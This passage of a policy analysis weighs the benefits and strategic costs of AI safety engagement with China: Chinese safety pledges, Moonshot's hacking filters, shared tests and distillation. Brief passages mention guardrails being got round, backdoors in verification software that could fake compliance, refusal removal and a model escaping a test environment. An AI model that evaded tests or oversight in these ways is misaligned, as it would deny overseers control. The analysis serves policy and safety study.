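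But the Chinese text left out the most demanding parts of the original. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence". It warns that the Chinese term for AI safety is ambiguous, so foreigners may see their own fears in a text about something else. Triolo explains that the word *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability. The warning is fair for the pledge as a whole, but the clause on uncontrollable behavior in agents and robots is hard to read as a reference to censorship.

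The drafters could have copied the Seoul text without any contact with foreigners, because it was on a public website. Its similarity to the pledge is therefore evidence that a foreign example mattered, but only weak evidence that engagement did. The other possible causes, DeepSeek's fame abroad and Zhipu's addition to the Entity List, don't explain the pledge well because both came after it.

### Moonshot's limits on hacking

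Moonshot announced its limits on October 24, 2026, about a week after the ministries published their draft export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A week is too short for the draft to have caused the limits, because Moonshot had to filter its data, train a very large model and test the result.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July, so Moonshot probably made the decision during the summer. The draft could explain why the company featured the limits so prominently in its announcement, but it explains the limits themselves only if Moonshot knew roughly what the draft would say. That is quite possible, since the Commerce Ministry was already consulting companies in early July, but Moonshot is not one of the three companies that CNAS names.

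That summer, Washington also threatened sanctions, American and British testers published results on K3's hacking ability, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The timing therefore rules out only the November talks, and probably the September ones, as causes.

A cause common to all the companies, such as expected Chinese rules or the growing power of their models, fits the changes better than a threat against Moonshot does. The three companies that the Commerce Ministry had reportedly called in all took precautions that autumn, but so did Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Z.ai moved before the others, although it was already on the Entity List and so had less to lose from a new threat of listing.

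The companies' changes also fit Chinese regulation fairly well. The draft controls would treat generating malware more harshly than finding vulnerabilities, and Tencent made a similar distinction when it chose what to filter from Hy4's training data. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the ministries were worried about attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. A downloadable hacking model could threaten both. Washington's complaint against Moonshot, by contrast, was about copying, which removing hacking data does not address.

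Much of the discussion in Track II dialogues has been about loss of control, where the labs have made less progress, so the dialogues are a less likely cause of the limits on hacking. The American and British tests are a more likely foreign cause because they measured hacking, but they were a way of studying the risk, not of engaging the labs.

It is harder to tell whether Moonshot was responding to expected regulation or to its own alarm, since either would explain limits on hacking soon after K3. The size of the limits is a small clue. A company frightened by its model might have delayed the weights or reduced its hacking ability further, but Moonshot kept to its planned release date, and K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking. A visible but modest reduction is consistent with a company that wants to reassure officials and keep publishing. It is also consistent with Moonshot being sincerely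 worried and the filtering not working very well.

### What would settle it

| Possible cause | Evidence for the 2024 pledges | Evidence for Moonshot's limits | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engagement | Moderate for influence on the wording, weak for the decision to sign | Very weak | The Seoul organizers' letters to Chinese companies; Moonshot's contacts with foreign testers |
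| Chinese officials | Fairly strong | Moderate | CAICT's dated drafts and invitations; ministry consultations with Moonshot before October |
| Foreign customers | Very weak | Weak | Safety requirements in buyers' contracts |
| American sanctions | Very weak | Weak | Moonshot's internal advice on how to avoid a listing |
| Stronger models | Weak | Moderate | Moonshot's own hacking tests, and the date on which it decided to filter |

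CAICT's drafts could show that foreign engagement had more or less influence on the pledges than it now appears. If the first draft predates May 2024, the Seoul text can have influenced only later versions. If a company declined to sign in Seoul and then asked CAICT for a domestic pledge, foreign engagement would deserve much of the credit, even though it seemed to have failed at the time.

Such records may stay private for years, but some evidence will come sooner because the export controls are still a draft. If the final version drops the provisions on hacking and Moonshot keeps filtering its data, expected regulation was probably not its main reason for filtering. If Moonshot stops filtering after the provisions are dropped, expected regulation probably was the main reason.

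Foreigners could also make their influence easier to detect by recommending a specific and unusual practice to some Chinese labs before others, such as testing a copy of each model after removing its refusals. If the labs that heard the advice first were also the first to adopt it, the case for engagement would be much stronger. But the other labs would get a useful safety test later.

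## What engagement could give away and how that can be limited

The strategic cost in the net-value formula varies a lot with the kind of contact. Advising a Chinese lab to test its models with the refusals removed gives away no secret, because researchers have already published ways to remove them. Giving the lab a working test for bioweapons knowledge might give away a secret.

Two analyses from 2025 cover most of the ways engagement could help a rival. A RAND commentary from January separates technical subjects, which could help Chinese developers build better models, from non-technical ones such as incident reporting, which carry less of that risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, check four areas of safety work for four risks: that cooperation advances AI everywhere, that it helps the rival more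 than oneself, that it exposes other national secrets, and that it gives the rival an opening to do harm. Both analyses explain how such losses could happen, but neither documents a case in which safety talks with China caused one.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety technique with other uses. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that get better ratings. Developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes them better at following ordinary instructions. RAND adds that the raters can reward any values they like, including Communist Party ideology.

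Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also help rivals, though less directly. According to RAND, interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired new model designs that are more efficient but no safer. More efficient designs most help labs that are short of chips, so a finding that saves an American lab a little money could be worth much more to a Chinese one.

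Chinese labs can read published papers to learn much of what engagement could give away. American safety researchers also co-wrote more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other country up to 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. The risk therefore comes mainly from sharing unpublished methods. A foreign lab can avoid most of this risk by sharing only what it would publish anyway, or methods that reduce a model's abilities, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data.

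A safety method that works can also increase risk by encouraging more dangerous use. RAND recounts that American policymakers were willing to help the Soviet Union lock its nuclear weapons against unauthorized use but were wary of helping Pakistan, because better control might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. Similarly, an army that trusts a model more may use it for more dangerous work. If a method cuts the risk of each use by 25%, total risk still rises if the number of risky uses grows by more than a third.

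### Tests that could become training material

A test of hacking ability usually consists of a set of tasks and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things. The model attempts the tasks, the program marks the successes, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. A lab that receives the test can therefore use it to train the ability the test was meant to detect.

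Even a lab that never trains on the test could use it as a guide. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can use its test score to check whether each change helps. They are more concerned about elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A newer technique of this kind could help a rival as soon as a tester mentioned it.

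Some tests also contain secrets that have little to do with AI. Estimating what an AI attack could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and a biological test has to specify which steps in making a pathogen are hard.

This risk is probably greater for biology than for hacking. Moonshot already had an internal hacking test good enough to measure the effect of its data filter, so another one would add little. Tests built on classified knowledge of pathogens would be much harder for a Chinese company to reproduce.

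Foreign testers can reduce the risk by keeping their test questions secret. A government institute can test a downloaded model and tell the developer if the model helps with a dangerous step, without sharing the questions. But the warning arrives after release, and the developer can't repeat the test on its next model.

Sheehan suggests that if a technical exchange seems too risky, the two sides can discuss general approaches to testing instead. They could also work on making tests reliable, for example by checking whether a model saw the questions during training. That would help both sides judge their results without teaching either how to make a weapon.

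### Access to models and shared systems

Joint testing may require one side to give the other access to an unreleased model or to the systems that test it. A dishonest partner could record the model's answers for distillation, look for weaknesses in its safeguards, or break into the testing system. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly written software. If the software was meant to verify an agreement, the backdoor would let that partner fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

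When foreign testers examine an unreleased model, the side that provides it bears most of the risk. That would be the United States if Chinese testers examined an American model, and Alibaba if British testers examined a Qwen model. Foreigners who want safer Chinese models mainly need access to those models, so they don't have to offer access to their own unless the Chinese side insists.

China may be unwilling, since it also worries about leaks. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE, Chinese officials told AI companies in the summer of 2026 that stealing or leaking proprietary model technology might become an offense under the 2015 National Security Law. Such a change would give Chinese researchers good reason to say less at workshops.

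The joint tests that Bucknall and colleagues describe were between the institutes of two allies, the United States and Britain, so they provide little evidence about the risk of testing with a rival. American access rules are already strict. Foreign users briefly lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 starting on June 12, 2026, days after the models' release, because researchers had got round Mythos 5's guardrails, according to RANE. Since the American government has withheld released models from foreign customers, it is unlikely to give Chinese testers access to unreleased ones.

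### Chips and time

Advanced chips would be the most valuable concession. Nobody can ensure that a company uses them for safety work, because chips that run safety tests can also train hacking models.

Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI safety. He argues that AI safety is complex and keeps changing, so progress requires "a genuine and sustained desire to tackle the issues" and won't come from a half-hearted concession to another country. If looser chip controls are all Chinese officials want from the dialogue, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

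His argument is convincing for testing, since a lab that doesn't want to find problems can easily run its tests badly. It is less convincing for a single visible act, such as keeping a model's weights private for six months, because anyone could see whether the company had done it, whatever its motives. Even so, shipping chips in return for such a commitment would be a poor trade, because chips work for years and the seller can't take them back. Rented computing would be safer to offer because the owner can end the lease.

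Washington has so far kept chip controls out of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the September round, although these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Engagement also takes time on one's own side, though preparing for meetings takes little. If 20 specialists each spent two weeks a year on it, they would use less than one person's working year. Much more time would be lost if, for example, an American lab held back a model until a Chinese lab did the same. The official talks so far haven't required any lab to wait, and R Street bases its warnings about agreements that bind only one side on cases involving battleships and biological weapons, not AI. A government that did want a joint delay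 could limit its losses by agreeing in advance on an end date and on what evidence of cheating would end the delay early.

### Which kinds of engagement carry the most risk

Bucknall and colleagues judge two of their four areas less risky than the others.

| Area | What the two sides would do | Main risk | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Write down good practice, such as what counts as an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to its own advantage | Lower |
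| Verification | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and its security | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Build or share software and computing | The rival uses it to build better models | Higher |
| Evaluations | Develop and run tests together | Elicitation methods, sensitive knowledge or access leak | Higher |

RAND would probably accept the low rating for protocols, but it considers it safer to avoid technical matters altogether, and verification is highly technical. Bucknall and colleagues make a more useful distinction between how technical a method is and how much it reveals. A method for proving something both sides already know, such as the size of a data center, reveals little even if the mathematics is difficult. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with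 certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so inspectors saw only what the treaty allowed.

Non-technical contact has its own risks. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have used an international body to promote standards that favor them, then enforced those standards on foreign companies in China, though they consider this more the exception than the rule. RAND thinks even talks about risk management could help a developer deploy AI faster and more dangerously. But it also thinks Americans have something to learn, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

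Neither analysis ranks the five kinds of engagement, but their reasoning suggests this order, from the least risky to the most:

| Kind of engagement | What it could give away | How to limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations to join company pledges | Legitimacy; the text itself is public | Publish who has kept the pledge |
| Official talks | Little, if they stay on incidents and general methods | Keep chips off the agenda |
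| Track II dialogue | Unpublished methods that a scientist mentions without thinking | Agree on topics beforehand; stick to published work |
| Exchange of testing methods | Elicitation tricks, test questions, access to systems | Share results and keep the tasks; test released weights |
| Material inducements | Computing power or model access that a firm can use for anything | Rent instead of selling; don't trade for promises |

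The middle of this order is uncertain. A Track II meeting about incident reporting is safer than an official meeting where a minister wants something to announce, and an exchange of public benchmarks is safer than either. Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to compare the benefits, and the safest activities may tend to be the least useful. A pledge gives away almost nothing, but no Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments had published the promised framework by late 2025. Testing an unreleased model gives away more, but a good test could stop a dangerous release.

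### Sheehan's rule for sharing

Sheehan offers a rule for choosing what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, it is probably one "that we would want even our adversaries to adopt". He admits that in some areas, learning how to test for an ability is close to learning how to build it, so both sides would have to monitor the balance closely.

The principle is reasonable, but the percentages have no standard meaning. If a method raises the share of jailbreaks a model resists from 60% to 70%, that can be reported as a 17% rise in resistance or as a 25% drop in harmful answers, from 40% to 30%.

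The figure for ability is even harder to interpret, because the progress a 2% gain represents depends on the scale. Raising a test score from 50% to 51% is a 2% gain. On CAISI's scale, using the same rough conversion to months as for Moonshot's data filter, that is about four days of progress, which hardly matters. But on Epoch AI's index, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a 2% gain is 2.9 points, which took the frontier about two and a half months. That would close about two fifths of a six-month gap.

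Only a few organizations could measure how much a technique improves a model. The lab that invents the technique can compare a model trained with it to one trained without it, and a government institute could repeat the comparison if the lab provided both models. But these tests would measure the effect on an American model. A technique that saves computing might help a Chinese lab much more if that lab is short of chips, and the only sure way to find out would be to share it.

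A rival could also take the gain in ability and ignore the safety part. Suppose each percentage point of added safety is worth 1 to the United States and the rival always takes the gain in ability. Sharing is then worthwhile if 25 times the probability that the rival also adopts the safety part exceeds the harm to the United States from the added ability. The table gives the probability needed for two made-up values of that harm.

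| Gain in the rival's ability | Each point costs 1 | Each point costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% | Never worth sharing |

If a gain in Chinese ability harms the United States no more than an equal gain in safety helps it, the technique in Sheehan's example is worth sharing despite almost any doubt about the rival's intentions. If the harm is five times as large, sharing it is worthwhile only if there is at least a 40% chance that the rival will use the safety part, and a technique that improves ability by 10% is never worth sharing.

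It therefore helps to ask whether a rival could take a method's capability benefit without its safety benefit. With RLHF it could, by rewarding helpful answers and leaving out the training on refusals. Filtering dangerous data offers no separate capability benefit to take. Incident warnings are similar, since a lab that learns how a rival's model escaped from a test gets a reason to check its own test environment and very little help in building a better model.

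The harm from a leaked secret also depends on how soon Chinese labs would have discovered it themselves. RAND discusses the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same secrets anyway, so secrecy only delays them. It replies that even a lead of months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. As the labs get closer to the frontier, secrecy probably delays them less, but each month of delay is a larger share of the remaining lead.

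### What Chinese labs can get without engagement

Engagement should be judged only on what it gives a rival beyond what the rival would get anyway. If American companies are right about distillation, Chinese labs have already taken far more from American models than a workshop could give them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for a busy customer's ordinary use.

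In the July 2026 dispute over Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and using such systems in Thailand. Bessent then threatened sanctions.

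Moonshot rejected the accusation of distillation. On July 27, China's commerce ministry said the accusations lacked factual or legal grounds, called the threats "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" if Washington harmed Chinese interests. Beijing also accused American firms of training their models on Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

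It is unclear how much distillation contributed to K3. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last weeks of development, unless it had access before Fable 5's launch. Moonshot could have started copying from older Claude models much earlier, and AsiaOne reports that Anthropic had linked 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who didn't think K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". OpenAI has accused Chinese labs of distillation, so Ball had no obvious reason to play it down. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's effect.

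Whichever side is right, the transfers in dispute did not depend on safety talks. Supporters of engagement can reasonably argue that canceling a workshop would not stop anyone from using fraudulent accounts or rented servers. That argument is weaker for secrets that never appear in a model's answers. A lab can use millions of exchanges with Claude to train its own model to write better code, but those exchanges won't reveal how Anthropic tests whether an unreleased model can help with pathogens. A meeting of specialists could be one of the easier ways to learn that.

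Critics answer that if much leaks out without engagement, the United States should restrict more, and there is some evidence that restriction works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the November rule on overseas computing cuts off its access entirely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures.

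A longer interval between launches would widen a lab's average gap to the frontier, even if each new model were as close at launch as the last. A lab that launches a model every six months, each four months behind the frontier at launch, is seven months behind on average, because its lag grows until the next launch. With a year between launches, the average is ten months.

The evidence is early and comes from anonymous sources, and companies may prefer to blame Washington for delays they would have had anyway. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 on November 23, with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the chip shortage is pushing Z.ai toward designs that need fewer chips.

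Restricting chips and distillation is compatible with talking about safety, as Sheehan's position shows. But a careless disclosure in a meeting is worth more to Chinese labs when they can copy less from American models, so tighter restrictions are a reason to be stricter about what specialists share.

### What restriction could cost

Sanctions could also close the channels through which foreigners reach the labs, though they haven't closed the official one so far. Two months after the July threats, the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue and incident channel, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry was still objecting to American sanctions in October. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures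 again in November, this time over the rule on overseas computing. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Four days later, Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, on how the countries were moving forward with the dialogue and incident channel.

Beijing evidently wants something from these talks and will put up with a good deal of pressure to keep them. Other disputes could still disrupt them, because the officials who discuss AI also negotiate trade. At the September meeting, Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, with a tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls both due to expire on November 10. A dispute over minerals could easily delay a meeting about AI incidents.

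The damage to contact with companies could be greater and harder to see. If Washington put Moonshot on the Entity List, American firms would need legal advice before working with it, as they already do with Z.ai. Some would stop answering its emails. The United States would then have less contact with the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though anyone could still download the model.

The Commerce Department could reduce this drawback by stating, when it lists a lab, which safety contacts need no license. Warnings about incidents, results of tests on published weights and discussion of published research are obvious candidates because none of them gives the lab controlled technology. American companies could then tell a listed lab that its model was dangerous without first asking a lawyer.
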